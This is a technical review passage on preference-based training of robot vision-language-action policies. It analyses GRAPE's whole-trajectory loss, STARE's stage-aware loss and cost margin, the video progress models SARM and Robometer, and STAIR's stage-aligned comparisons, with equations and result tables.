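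The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-h)$ depends on the pair as a whole and not on the step $t$, so it gives the same weight to pushing up each action in the preferred trajectory and pushing down each action in the rejected one. As the policy learns to tell the two trajectories apart, $h$ grows and the factor shrinks equally for all the actions, from $0.5\beta$ at the start to $0.12\beta$ when $h$ reaches 2.

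Suppose a robot tries twice to put a cup on a plate. Both attempts succeed, and the policy gives both the same probability, so the stage costs determine which attempt ranks higher.

| Stage | Cost in the first attempt | Cost in the second attempt | Better attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.1 | 0.1 | Equal |
| Carry | 0.6 | 0.1 | Second |
| Place | 0.1 | 0.9 | First |
| Sum | 0.8 | 1.1 | First |

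The external scores are $e^{-0.8}=0.45$ and $e^{-1.1}=0.33$, so the first attempt wins. TPO then makes all of the first attempt's actions more likely, including the clumsy carrying, and all of the second attempt's actions less likely, including the smooth carrying. The update is right for the placing, wrong for the carrying and pointless for the grasp. The program measured that the second attempt carried the cup better, but the loss doesn't use that measurement.

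The same weight can change behaviour by different amounts. If the policy already takes an action almost every time, making it more likely has little effect. If both attempts contain the same action in the same state, the two pushes cancel. Errors like the one in the carrying stage could also average out over many pairs, although 15 pairs allow little averaging.

Zhang and colleagues say the uniform push is an advantage because it steers the whole sequence of actions towards the final goal. *STARE-VLA* (2025), which develops a stage-level version of TPO, objects that a preference between full trajectories doesn't show which stage was responsible for it. *Temporal GRPO* (2026) describes the same problem in a reinforcement-learning method that scores each attempt by its final outcome and gives every action in it the same credit. Attempts that progressed through the stages quite differently can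 receive identical training signals.

### Success in simulation and on a real arm

Zhang and colleagues compared GRAPE with three other models. Two, OpenVLA and a smaller policy named Octo, learned only by imitation. The third was OpenVLA after *step-wise* preference training, in which the preferences apply to single steps.

The experiments used two simulated environments. SimplerEnv imitates real robot set-ups, and the four training tasks there were putting a carrot on a plate, an eggplant in a basket, a spoon on a towel and one cube on another. Further tests changed the objects, their sizes and shapes, or the wording of the instructions. The LIBERO experiment used four of that environment's groups of household tasks, with ten tasks in each. The preference datasets were small, with 80 trajectories for SimplerEnv and 20 for LIBERO.

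The real-world test used a Franka arm on 30 tasks, with ten attempts per task. Some tasks repeated the training conditions, and others introduced new backgrounds, objects, actions or instructions. The object positions were the same for every model.

| Average success rate (%) | Octo, imitation | OpenVLA, imitation | OpenVLA, step-wise preferences | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv | 18.6 | 29.5 | 33.7 | 43.1 |
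| LIBERO | 73.9 | 74.7 | 76.2 | 80.2 |
| Real robot, 300 attempts | 5.7 | 32.3 | 39.3 | 50.3 |

In 300 attempts each on the real robot, GRAPE succeeded 151 times, step-wise training 118 times and imitation 97 times. Luck in the attempts alone is unlikely to explain GRAPE's lead of 33 over step-wise training, though training the models again might produce a different gap. The lead also varied by type of task. Under the training conditions, GRAPE succeeded in 67.5% of attempts and step-wise training in 50%. With reworded instructions, GRAPE succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts (50%) and step-wise training in 18 (45%).

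The paper's headline gains are relative. GRAPE's 46.1% improvement over imitation on SimplerEnv is a rise of 13.6 percentage points, and its 7.36% improvement on LIBERO is a rise of 5.5 points. The abstract's 51.79% gain on familiar tasks is the average of two relative gains, from 45% to 67.5% on the real robot and from 28% to 43% on SimplerEnv. Zhang and colleagues also report an "average improvement of 33.14%" over step-wise training in simulation, but that figure is the sum of the relative gains on SimplerEnv (27.9%) and LIBERO (5.2%), and the average is 16.6%.

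The SimplerEnv results also include how often the arm grasped the object, which shows where in the task it improved. After imitation, the arm grasped the object in 51.4% of attempts, and 57% of those grasps led to success. With GRAPE, these figures rose to 67.3% and 64%. Most of the gain came from better grasping, but the later stages improved too. A label for the whole trajectory can therefore improve more than one stage, even though the loss does not distinguish between stages.

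Most of the improvement came in the first round of training. Two further rounds of attempts, ranking and training raised the average success rate on SimplerEnv only from 43.1% to 44.9%.

### The ranking matters more than the loss

Zhang and colleagues then removed one term of the score at a time and repeated the SimplerEnv test. They also tried a much simpler rule that pairs a random successful attempt with a random failed one.

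| Rule for choosing the pairs | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full score | 43.1 |
| Without the policy's own probability | 38.6 |
| Without the stage costs | 36.8 |
| Without the success flag | 34.4 |
| Random success against random failure | 34.6 |

All five versions use the TPO loss, so the differences between them come from the choice of pairs. With random pairs, TPO beat step-wise training by less than one point. GRAPE beat step-wise training by more than nine points on SimplerEnv, but most of that lead disappears without the ranking score. Choosing useful pairs of attempts to compare may therefore matter more than applying the preference to whole attempts.

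Without the success flag, the score did no better than random pairs of successes and failures, as one might expect when the costs only check the gripper's position. Leaving out the stage costs lowered performance by 6.3 points, which is harder to explain because the published formula gives them almost no influence on the ranking. The code could be scaling the terms differently. Variation between training runs could also contribute to the drop, since the paper gives a single figure for each version.

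### Where did the step labels come from?

Zhang and colleagues attribute GRAPE's lead over step-wise training to whole-trajectory learning, which they say avoids the noise in low-level steps. Judging that claim requires knowing how they labelled the steps, but they write only that the baseline optimizes "preferences defined at each step". They don't say who or what chose the better action, and the instructions published with the code cover only training on pairs of whole trajectories.

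Each step may have inherited the verdict on its trajectory, so that the winner's tenth action counted as better than the loser's tenth action. Such labels would add no information about where the attempt went wrong. They would also often compare actions from different situations, because by the tenth step one arm may already hold the cup while the other is still reaching for it. Or a program may have scored different actions in the same state. The result would then depend on how accurately the program distinguished good actions from bad ones.

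The experiment shows that GRAPE beat one baseline of unknown quality. It does not show whether accurate labels for single steps would do worse than whole-trajectory labels. The experiment also did not include stage-level comparisons, although GRAPE had already calculated the stage costs needed to make them.

The whole-trajectory loss did worse than proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, in an independent test that used a cruder ranking and two random seeds. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, trained OpenVLA on a simulated pick-and-place task. As in GRAPE, they inferred preferences between trajectories from rewards, but they used only a sparse reward for completing stages so that every algorithm they compared would learn from the same information. PPO collects new attempts from the policy throughout training.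 It also trains a second network to predict the remaining reward, and uses those predictions to estimate each action's advantage.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. The sparse reward made it hard to tell better trajectories from worse ones, and the fixed recordings did not match the situations the trained policy later encountered. The first reason fits the GRAPE ablation, where TPO also lost most of its advantage without a detailed score. But PPO differs from TPO in both how it gathers data and how it assigns credit, so the test cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

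### Rewriting the costs for safety or speed

Because the score is made of separate costs, it is easy to adapt to a new aim. GPT-4o can write collision costs for safety or path costs for efficiency, and lowering a cost's threshold makes it count at smaller values. Zhang and colleagues trained separate models for safety, efficiency and task completion.

| Model | Collision rate, real (%) | Steps, real | Success, real (%) | Collision rate, simulated (%) | Steps, simulated | Success, simulated (%) |
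|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 53.3 | 142.3 | 34.6 | 66.5 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| GRAPE for task completion | 38.6 | 131.7 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 70.2 | 42.5 |
| GRAPE for safety | 29.8 | 146.1 | 54.3 | 46.0 | 74.5 | 37.0 |
| GRAPE for efficiency | 58.5 | 125.8 | 51.7 | 57.5 | 64.9 | 38.5 |

The paper reports that the model trained with the safety costs had 37.44% fewer collisions than the imitation model, and the model trained with the efficiency costs had 11.15% shorter runs. Both figures are averages over the real robot and the simulation. But the task-completion model also collided less and finished sooner than the imitation model, so part of each gain came from preference training in general. Compared with the task-completion model, the safety model had about 23% fewer collisions in both settings, and the efficiency model's runs were about 6% shorter on average. These smaller figures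 are better estimates of the effect of changing the aim.

The safety model took more steps than the imitation model, and the efficiency model collided more often on the real robot. Both succeeded less often than the task-completion model, but far more often than the imitation model.

In one demonstration, an obstacle stood between a white box and the black pot it had to go into. The imitation model failed. The task-completion model put the box in the pot but hit the obstacle on the way, while the safety model went around it.

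The sample code measures efficiency crudely. It divides the distance between the gripper and its target by an assumed step size of 0.01 and rounds down, which estimates how many steps remain from a given position, not how many the arm has taken. In the grape example, the efficiency cost is therefore the task-completion cost multiplied by 100 and rounded down. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to set the thresholds for each aim by hand, which takes expertise and can introduce that person's biases into the computed labels.

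## STARE: a separate comparison and cost margin for each stage

GRAPE calculates a cost for every stage, but its loss uses only the preference between whole attempts. STARE (stage-aware reinforcement) treats each stage separately in the loss. *STARE-VLA*, by Feng Xu, Guangyao Zhai and colleagues (December 2025), adds it to two existing training methods. STA-TPO combines STARE with TPO, GRAPE's whole-trajectory loss, and learns by comparing pairs of recorded attempts. STA-PPO combines it with PPO and uses no comparisons. Instead, the robot keeps practising and earns extra reward for progress within a stage.

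Xu and colleagues argue that treating each stage separately matters more for robot movements than for text. Sentences describing a picture can often be reordered without harm, but a robot must grasp a cup before placing it. The stages also differ in difficulty. Reaching and carrying only require getting close to a target, while grasping and placing require precision.

### Where one stage ends and the next begins

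Hand-written rules divide each attempt into stages based on the positions of the gripper and the object. For a pick-and-place task, the rules detect four events.

| Boundary | Event |
|---|---|
| Reach to grasp | The gripper touches the object |
| Grasp to transport | The grasped object rises above a small height |
| Transport to place | The object comes within a set distance of its goal |
| Place to success | The gripper has let go and the object stays in the goal region |

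The paper's appendix describes the first boundary slightly differently, as a distance equal to the object's size, which is 3 cm for the cubes in one task. Other tasks have different stages. Pushing a cube consists of reaching, pushing and a final adjustment at the goal, and standing a peg on its end consists of reaching, grasping, lifting and turning it upright.

A stage can begin only when the one before it has ended with the right event, so an arm that never lifts the cup stays in the grasp stage until time runs out. STA-TPO also compares two attempts at a stage only if the previous stage succeeded. Comparing the movements of an arm with an empty gripper to a proper carry would teach the robot nothing about carrying.

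This rule locates some errors without using any costs. Suppose the losing arm never got hold of the cup. TPO would make all of the winner's actions more likely, including the carrying and placing. STA-TPO would update only the reach and the grasp, because the pair contains no information about the later stages. But if both arms got as far as placing, the rule excludes no stages.

### The cost of a stage

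The cost of reaching is the average distance between the gripper and the object during that stage. If the stage lasts $T_k$ steps, its cost is

$$C_k(\tau)=\frac{1}{T_k}\sum_{t\in\text{stage }k}\big\|x_{\text{gripper}}(t)-x_{\text{object}}(t)\big\|.$$

The grasp cost is the same kind of average, measured from the point between the gripper's fingers to the point where they should hold the object. For carrying, placing, pushing and pulling, the cost is the average distance from the object to its goal. For lifting, it is the average height error, and for turning a peg upright, it is the peg's average angle from vertical.

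GRAPE has a language model write cost functions for each task. STARE's cost functions are fixed formulas that apply to any task with the same kind of stage, and unlike GRAPE's sample function for placing, they use the object's position as well as the gripper's. But an average over time is an odd measure of quality. If a gripper approaches a small cube in four steps, at distances of 20, 15, 10 and 5 cm, the average is 12.5 cm. If it then hovers at 5 cm for four more steps before closing in, the average falls to 8.75 cm, so the slower reach gets the better score. An arm that starts further away also gets a higher cost for an equally good reach.

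### The stage-aware loss

For each stage, STA-TPO first measures how much more likely the policy has made the recorded actions since training began, averaged over the steps of the stage:

$$q_k(\tau)=\frac{1}{T_k}\sum_{t\in\text{stage }k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

It then subtracts the stage cost, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, which gives $\hat q_k(\tau)=q_k(\tau)-\lambda C_k(\tau)$. The loss applies the usual sigmoid to each of the $K$ stages separately and averages the results:

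$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{STA-TPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(\hat q_k(\tau^+)-\hat q_k(\tau^-)\big)\Big)\right].$$

TPO scales the update for the whole pair by one factor. STA-TPO uses a separate sigmoid for each stage, which by itself changes training because each stage's update is scaled by its own factor. If the policy already separates the two reaches clearly but not the two placings, the update for the reach shrinks while the update for the placing stays large.

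The loss compares stages, but it uses preference labels computed for whole trajectories. Xu and colleagues took two recorded trajectories, added up the reward in each and labelled the one with more reward as preferred, for example a success over a failure. Their published algorithm then cuts both trajectories into stages. Every stage of the preferred trajectory counts as preferred, even if that stage went better in the other trajectory. The costs could be used to compare the stages themselves, but neither the algorithm nor the description of the data includes this step.

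### What the cost margin does to the update

The costs come from recorded positions, so they don't depend on the policy's parameters. They can't change which actions the update makes more or less likely. They can only change how strongly it does so. To see how, let the cost margin be

$$m_k=C_k(\tau^-)-C_k(\tau^+),$$

which is positive if the preferred attempt did the stage better. The gradient for one pair is then

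$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,\nabla_\theta\big(q_k(\tau^+)-q_k(\tau^-)\big),\qquad w_k=\sigma\Big(-\beta\big(q_k(\tau^+)-q_k(\tau^-)+\lambda m_k\big)\Big).$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference and both $q$ terms are zero. With $\beta=\lambda=1$, a cost margin of 1 gives a weight of 0.27, a margin of 0 gives 0.50, and a margin of −1 gives 0.73. As printed, the loss therefore gives the most weight to the stages where the preferred attempt did worse, where its inherited label is most likely to be wrong.

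The two cup attempts from the discussion of GRAPE show the effect. The first attempt has the lower total cost, although the second carried the cup better. The table also includes the weights the loss would produce if the margin had the opposite sign.

| Stage | Winner's cost | Loser's cost | Cost margin | Is the label right for this stage? | Weight as printed | Weight with the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
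| Grasp | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Neither attempt was better | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Carry | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 | No | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Place | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.31 | 0.69 |

TPO weights all three stages equally. In the STA-TPO loss as printed, the misleading lesson about the carrying stage has twice the weight of the correct lesson about the placing stage.

The difference persists as training continues. To bring a stage's weight down to 0.27, the policy has to raise $q_k(\tau^+)-q_k(\tau^-)$ to 1 if the margin is 0, and to 2 if the margin is −1. If the margin is 1, the policy doesn't have to change. So the trained policy will tend to copy the winner most closely in the stages where the winner did badly.

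Subtracting a cost has this effect because the Bradley–Terry loss treats a stage's score as having a known part, the cost, and an unknown part, which the policy has to supply. The more of a preference the costs explain, the less the policy has to learn. If the winner's lower costs fully explained the labels, the best fit would leave the policy unchanged. This might be useful if the cost were a nuisance variable whose influence should be removed, but here it measures what the robot should improve.

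Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, put a margin of the opposite sign into DPO. Their loss for a pair of responses is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y^+)-\hat r(y^-)-\Delta\big),$$

where $\hat r(y)$ is DPO's usual term for a response and the offset $\Delta$ grows with the difference in quality between the two responses. The policy must now separate a good answer from a terrible one by more than it separates two answers of similar quality. In most of their experiments, the offset was the logarithm of the difference in scores, so a pair whose scores differ by $x$ starts with a weight of $x/(1+x)$. A difference of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.09 and a difference of 1.9 gives 0.66, so clear differences count for much more than near-ties.

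The offset version helped most when data were scarce. In a toxicity test with 8,000 or 9,000 training pairs, ordinary DPO barely reduced toxicity, while the offset version cut it almost by half. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods were closer. On summaries, where the offsets came from people's quality scores, the gain was less consistent. GPT-4 preferred the offset version's summaries over DPO's in 48% to 62% of cases, depending on how much randomness the models used when generating text. Amini and colleagues did not test a reversed offset, so their results don't show how much harm one would do.

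Xu and colleagues seem to have intended the same effect. Their appendix describes the costs as a margin that directs the updates "toward stages where the chosen and rejected trajectories differ the most". When the winner did those stages better, the printed formula gives them the smallest weights, and reversing the sign would produce the described effect. The experiments may have used a different formula, but there appears to be no public code to check.

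Relabelling each stage by its cost would prevent negative margins and make the direction of every push consistent with the costs. But with the sign as printed, the weights would still be largest for near-ties and smallest for the clearest differences.

The size of the effect also depends on $\lambda$ and $\beta$, which are missing from the paper's training settings. If distances are in metres, two attempts at grasping a small cube might differ in cost by 0.05. With $\lambda=\beta=1$, this difference lowers the weight only from 0.50 to 0.49, whereas a peg leaning half a radian (about 29 degrees) more lowers it to 0.38. If every stage uses the same $\lambda$, the margin could be negligible for distances but substantial for angles.

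### Short stages count for more

STA-TPO makes a second change that has nothing to do with costs. Xu and colleagues write the TPO loss with an average over all the steps in a trajectory, whereas GRAPE uses a sum. In an attempt of $T$ steps, every action then has a share of $1/T$. STA-TPO averages within each stage first and then over the stages, so an action in stage $k$ has a share of $1/(KT_k)$. Dividing one by the other gives the change in each action's weight:

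$$\frac{1/(KT_k)}{1/T}=\frac{T}{KT_k}.$$

Suppose an attempt of 80 steps has four stages, which now count equally however long they last. If the grasp takes 10 steps, the weight of each of its actions doubles from 1/80 to 1/40. If the carry takes 30 steps, the weight of each of its actions falls by a third.

This probably helps, since grasping and placing are short and tend to decide whether the attempt succeeds. It also limits the influence of long failures. If a losing arm fumbles for 50 steps without grasping the cup, those 50 actions together have the same weight as the winner's 10-step grasp.

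No experiment in the paper separates this change from the cost margin, or isolates the separate sigmoids or the rule that skips a stage if the previous one failed. The paper removes single components only from STA-PPO, which doesn't use this loss. Training STA-TPO with $\lambda=0$ would show what the costs contribute, because the other three changes would stay in place.

### How the robots performed

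Xu and colleagues tested the methods in simulation on two vision-language-action models: OpenVLA, which GRAPE also used, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. They used the four SimplerEnv tasks that GRAPE trained on and four tasks from another simulator, ManiSkill3, in which a robot arm stacks, pushes and pulls cubes and stands a peg upright. TPO and STA-TPO trained on the same preference data, 50 pairs of attempts per task, for the same number of steps.

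| Average success rate (%) | Imitation | GRAPE (TPO) | STA-TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 41.7 | 43.9 | 51.6 |
| π0.5, SimplerEnv | 57.1 | 53.6 | 60.5 |
| OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 20.8 |
| π0.5, ManiSkill3 | 24.6 | 22.6 | 27.7 |

(The paper gives 25.6% for π0.5 after imitation on ManiSkill3, but its results for the four tasks average 24.6%.)

STA-TPO beat TPO in all four comparisons. With 300 test attempts per task, the standard error of the difference between two of these averages is about 2 points on SimplerEnv and a little less on ManiSkill3. The leads of 7.7 and 6.9 points on SimplerEnv and 5.1 points for π0.5 on ManiSkill3 are too large to explain by chance in the test attempts. The lead of 2.8 points for OpenVLA on ManiSkill3 is less certain. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs. The paper reports averaging over three random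 seeds, but its tables don't give the spread.

The improvement over imitation is harder to judge. Xu and colleagues evaluated TPO and STA-TPO after every 1,000 of the 50,000 training steps and reported the highest of the 50 scores. If all 50 versions were equally good and their results were independent, the highest score on SimplerEnv would still be expected to exceed the true average by about 3 points through chance. Successive versions resemble each other, so the actual inflation is probably smaller. It should affect TPO and STA-TPO about equally, but the paper doesn't report whether the imitation models were selected the same way, and STA-TPO improved π0.5 over imitation by only 3.4 points on SimplerEnv and 3.1 points on ManiSkill3.

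GRAPE did much worse in the re-test than in its own paper. Zhang and colleagues reported a gain of 13.6 points over imitation on SimplerEnv, whereas the re-test found a gain of 2.2 points for OpenVLA and a drop of 3.5 points for π0.5. But the re-test left out much of what makes GRAPE effective. It labelled pairs by total reward instead of GRAPE's ranking score, and its SimplerEnv recordings came from another model, Octo, rather than from the policy being trained. In GRAPE's own experiments, random pairs of successes and failures gave a gain of only 5.1 points. The re-test is therefore a fair comparison of the two loss functions on the same data, but it doesn't show how well the full GRAPE method works.

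The loss for π0.5 may also have a technical cause. The model produces movements through flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into an action but doesn't directly provide the action probabilities that a DPO-style objective requires.

More than two thirds of STA-TPO's lead over TPO with OpenVLA on SimplerEnv came from stacking a green block on a yellow one, where success rose from 22.7% with TPO to 43.7% with STA-TPO. The other gains were 6.7 points for putting a spoon on a towel, 2.3 for a carrot on a plate and 0.6 for an eggplant in a basket. Xu and colleagues also measured how often the arm completed each stage after completing the one before, both when stacking the blocks and when standing the peg upright. They found the largest improvements in grasping, placing and turning the peg.

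The published grasp rates allow a similar check across all four SimplerEnv tasks.

| Model and training | Attempts with a grasp (%) | Grasps that led to success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, imitation | 67.8 | 61 |
| OpenVLA, TPO | 72.3 | 61 |
| OpenVLA, STA-TPO | 83.0 | 62 |
| π0.5, imitation | 85.7 | 67 |
| π0.5, TPO | 79.3 | 68 |
| π0.5, STA-TPO | 79.6 | 76 |

The two models improved at different stages. OpenVLA grasped the object more often but was hardly better at finishing the task afterwards. With π0.5, STA-TPO grasped about as often as TPO and less often than imitation, but turned more of its grasps into successes. In both cases the improvement may have come in a short, precise stage. This fits the explanation that STA-TPO gives short stages more weight, which could hold even if the cost margin didn't help.

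### Practice in the simulator matters more

STA-PPO needs no preference labels. The robot practises in the simulator and receives extra reward when it makes progress in its current stage. For reaching, the measure of progress is

$$\Phi(s)=\sigma\left(1-\frac{\text{distance from gripper to object}}{\text{size of the object}}\right),$$

and the other stages have similar formulas. At each step, the program adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to the ordinary reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, here 0.99. This is potential shaping, so it leaves the best policy unchanged. It can make learning faster, because the robot no longer has to complete the task by chance before it receives any signal.

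Xu and colleagues compared STA-PPO with existing online methods that had no stage signals. For OpenVLA, they used the PPO method of Liu, Gao and colleagues, and for π0.5, a method designed for flow-based models. They also tested a full pipeline of imitation, then STA-TPO, then STA-PPO.

| Average success rate (%) | Online learning without stage signals | STA-PPO | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
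| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 92.5 | 94.6 | 98.0 |
| π0.5, SimplerEnv | 79.6 | 84.5 | 91.5 |
| OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | 70.5 | 93.4 | 96.4 |
| π0.5, ManiSkill3 | 80.1 | 86.7 | 89.9 |

On SimplerEnv, online practice raised OpenVLA from 41.7% to 92.5% without any information about stages, while replacing TPO with STA-TPO added 7.7 points. But the online methods had far more experience to learn from. They trained for 600,000 simulated steps, or at least 10,000 attempts of up to 60 steps each, while STA-TPO had 100 recorded attempts per task. Collecting that much experience is inexpensive in a simulator but not on a real arm.

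The stage signals helped most on the tasks where ordinary PPO had the lowest success rates. In ManiSkill3, they raised OpenVLA's success rate from 64.0% to 92.7% at stacking cubes and from 32.0% to 89.7% at standing a peg upright, but only from 95.7% to 96.0% at pushing a cube. When Xu and colleagues switched off the signals for the last stage of stacking or uprighting, success fell by more than 20%. Switching them off for an early stage caused a smaller drop, which they attribute to the robot's ability to correct early mistakes later.

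As printed, the shaping formula also briefly penalizes the robot for moving to the next stage. The measure of progress is about 0.73 at the end of a good grasp, but the measure for carrying starts at 0.50, so the robot loses about 0.23 when it lifts the object and starts the carrying stage. The drop does no lasting harm, since PPO can learn that more reward follows, but a measure that continued from one stage to the next would avoid it.

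The full pipeline beat STA-PPO alone by 3 to 7 points, so training on recorded preferences before online practice seems to help. But this step also gives the policy additional training, and the paper includes no pipeline with ordinary TPO in the middle, so it is unknown whether the step has to be done stage by stage.

### Stages and progress from video

All of STARE's rules need the exact positions of the gripper, the object and the goal. These are available at every step in a simulator, but not in a real kitchen. Some objects also have no single position that captures the state of the task. For example, a T-shirt can be in the right place but still crumpled. Two other projects estimate progress from video, which removes the need for exact positions, but neither uses its estimates in a stage-by-stage preference loss.

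In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise, from camera images and joint positions, which stage the robot is in and how far it has progressed through that stage. People marked the stage boundaries by watching recordings and noting the frames where each sub-task began and ended. They didn't judge how well the robot had done each sub-task, but they flagged serious mistakes so the researchers could exclude those recordings.

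Earlier models often used elapsed time as the measure of progress, so that a frame halfway through a recording counted as 50% done. This goes wrong with laundry, because one shirt may take much longer to flatten than another. Chen and colleagues found that the same state, a fully flattened shirt, could get any value from 0.2 to 0.8. They therefore calculated the average share of the time $\alpha_k$ that each stage takes across all recordings, and used those shares to fix the boundaries. For a frame $t$ in a stage that runs from frame $s_k$ to frame $e_k$, the progress is

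$$y_t=\sum_{j<k}\alpha_j+\alpha_k\,\frac{t-s_k}{e_k-s_k}.$$

If picking up the shirt takes 10% of the time on average and flattening it takes 50%, the moment when the shirt is flat is always labeled 0.6. Within a stage, the labels still rise with elapsed time, so a pause halfway through the flattening counts as progress. To teach the model about setbacks, the researchers also trained it on recordings that partly ran backwards.

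In a test on 36 attempts by a real robot to fold T-shirts (12 successes, 12 partial successes and 12 failures), the model sorted 35 correctly. ReWiND, an earlier model that learned progress from frame numbers, sorted 27 correctly. Without the backward recordings, the new model sorted only 30 correctly and rated failures too highly. On a second task, unloading a dish rack, the gap was smaller, at 30 correct against 28.

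Chen and colleagues then used the progress estimates to decide which parts of 200 hours of human demonstrations a robot should imitate. They estimated progress at the beginning and end of each short stretch of movement. Stretches with a large gain received full weight, those with a small gain received less, and those that went backwards received none.

| Successful attempts out of 12 | From a flat shirt | From a crumpled shirt |
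|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all demonstrations | 1 | 0 |
| Imitation of demonstrations under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| Demonstrations weighted by ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| Demonstrations weighted by SARM | 10 | 8 |

With a crumpled shirt, 8 successes against imitation's 0 is a clear improvement. The lead over ReWiND is less certain because each method had only 12 attempts. The weighting addresses TPO's problem with a clumsy carry in a successful attempt, because it can favour the good parts of a recording over the bad ones. But it rewards progress rather than care, so a fast, rough fold could get as much weight as a neat one.

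The method still needs people to define the stages of each new task and mark them in hundreds of recordings. *SARM2* (2026) tries to avoid this with a single model that sorts video into 22 classes of basic action shared by many tasks.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) addressed the related problem of learning progress from failures. A successful demonstration can be labelled automatically by letting progress rise steadily from 0 to 1. In a failed attempt, progress may rise, fall and rise again, and someone would have to decide, for example, how much of the task is done when a cup lies on its side. People can draw such curves, as in reward sketching, but not for a million recordings. It is much easier to say that the successful attempt was better than the failed one.

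Robometer therefore combines the two kinds of label. The model estimates progress for every frame, which it learns mainly from successful recordings, and predicts which of two recordings shows the task done better. The pairs need no new human judgements. They match a success with a failure, an attempt that got further with one that stopped earlier, a recording of the right task with one of a different task, or a normal recording with one that runs partly backwards. The training data contain more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot.

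A separate output of the same network predicts the result of the comparison, whereas the Bradley–Terry reward model would use the sum of the frame rewards. A comparison of whole attempts therefore affects the frame estimates only through the parts of the network they share. Information about where an error occurs has to come from other data, chiefly the reversed recordings, for which the exact times when progress falls are known.

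Liang and colleagues tested what each ingredient contributes, using recordings from places that were not in the model's training data. They measured how well the estimates ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts, on a scale from −1 to 1. They also measured whether progress rose steadily within a successful attempt.

| Training labels | Order of attempts | Gap in final reward between success and failure | Steady rise within a success |
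|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-by-frame progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| With whole-trajectory preferences, but no failures | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| With preferences and failures | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.94 |

The model trained only on progress could follow a successful attempt almost perfectly, but it barely distinguished success from failure. Whole-trajectory preferences fixed much of this, even before the researchers added any real failures. The frame-by-frame labels were more detailed but not sufficient, because they came from successful attempts and lacked the information about bad attempts that the whole-trajectory preferences supplied.

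The better estimates also helped a real robot learn. A policy that began with a 20% success rate on a one-stage task reached 85% within 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards. With rewards from RoboReward, a competing model that rates progress from 1 to 5, it reached 55%. RoboReward often gave the top rating when the robot did the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object.

In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues used a vision-language model to split a task into two stages. The robot moved on to the second stage when Robometer's output, based on the video, indicated that the first was complete. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward, though each result comes from only 20 test attempts. This method comes close to replacing STARE's position thresholds with a camera. Video alone doesn't reveal some errors, however. For example, Robometer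 can't measure how firmly the gripper holds an object, so it may not detect a weak grasp until the object slips.

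## STAIR: comparing only behaviour from the same stage

STAIR (stage-aligned reward learning) changes which comparisons the judge sees, whereas the similarly named STARE changes how the learning rule uses a comparison. Yao Luan, Ni Mu and colleagues presented *STAIR* at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. The judge compares short segments instead of whole attempts, and STAIR trains a reward model on the answers with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

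Suppose a program picks two segments at random from recordings of a robot opening a window. One shows the arm moving towards the handle, and the other shows it already holding the handle and sliding the window. A judge who prefers the second segment gives little information about how well the arm did either movement. Luan and colleagues call this problem *stage misalignment*.

Suppose a good reach scores 1, a clumsy reach scores 0, and the judge gives every sliding segment 5 extra points. Against a clumsy slide, which scores 5, the good reach loses 98.2% of the time and the clumsy reach loses 99.3%. The slide wins almost every time in both cases, so the judge's choice provides almost no information about the quality of the reach. If the judge compares the two reaches instead, the good one wins 73% of the time.

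Luan and colleagues also draw on event segmentation theory, the psychological theory that people divide what they watch into separate events. They argue that comparing across a boundary between events should take more mental effort and give less reliable answers, but they did not measure effort or reliability.

### People favour later segments

Luan and colleagues tested whether people prefer some stages to others by showing labellers pairs of 20-step segments from a policy that had already learned to open the window. The labellers chose the segment that did better at achieving the objective, or called the two indistinguishable. They clearly favoured segments that started later in the attempt, and the same pattern appeared in other tasks.

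This evidence is weak because the labellers were the experimenters themselves, they gave only 20 answers per task, and the paper doesn't report how many took part. The instructions may also have encouraged the result, because they described the target behaviour as the window sliding to a clearly open position, which an early segment can't show. Still, the result fits Knox and colleagues' finding that people only partly allow for a clip's starting position. If people judged by regret alone, they would be nearly indifferent between segments from an expert.

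Luan and colleagues also tried to show that such tasks have stages. They trained a network to guess from a single state how many steps into the attempt it occurred, and it was right 81% of the time. From this they derived a lower bound of 0.66 (0.81 squared) on a measure of how cleanly attempts divide into stages, where 1 is perfect. But high accuracy shows that the state changes predictably over time, which can happen without distinct stages. For example, an arm moving steadily in a straight line would also be in a different place at every step.

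### How many comparisons does mixing stages cost?

The theory in *STAIR* uses a simplified task. The stages form a chain, each stage is a single state with several possible actions, and every action leads to the next stage. The argument then treats learning as sorting. A list of $n$ items has $n!$ possible orders, and a yes/no answer can at best halve the number that remain, so sorting the list takes about $\log_2(n!)$ answers. With four stages of five actions each,

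$$\log_2(20!)\approx 61,\qquad 4\log_2(5!)\approx 28.$$

Ranking all 20 actions together takes about 61 comparisons, while ranking the five actions within each of the four stages takes about 28 in total. For $N$ stages with $A$ actions each, Luan and colleagues conclude that mixing stages requires on the order of $NA\log(NA)$ additional comparisons in the worst case.

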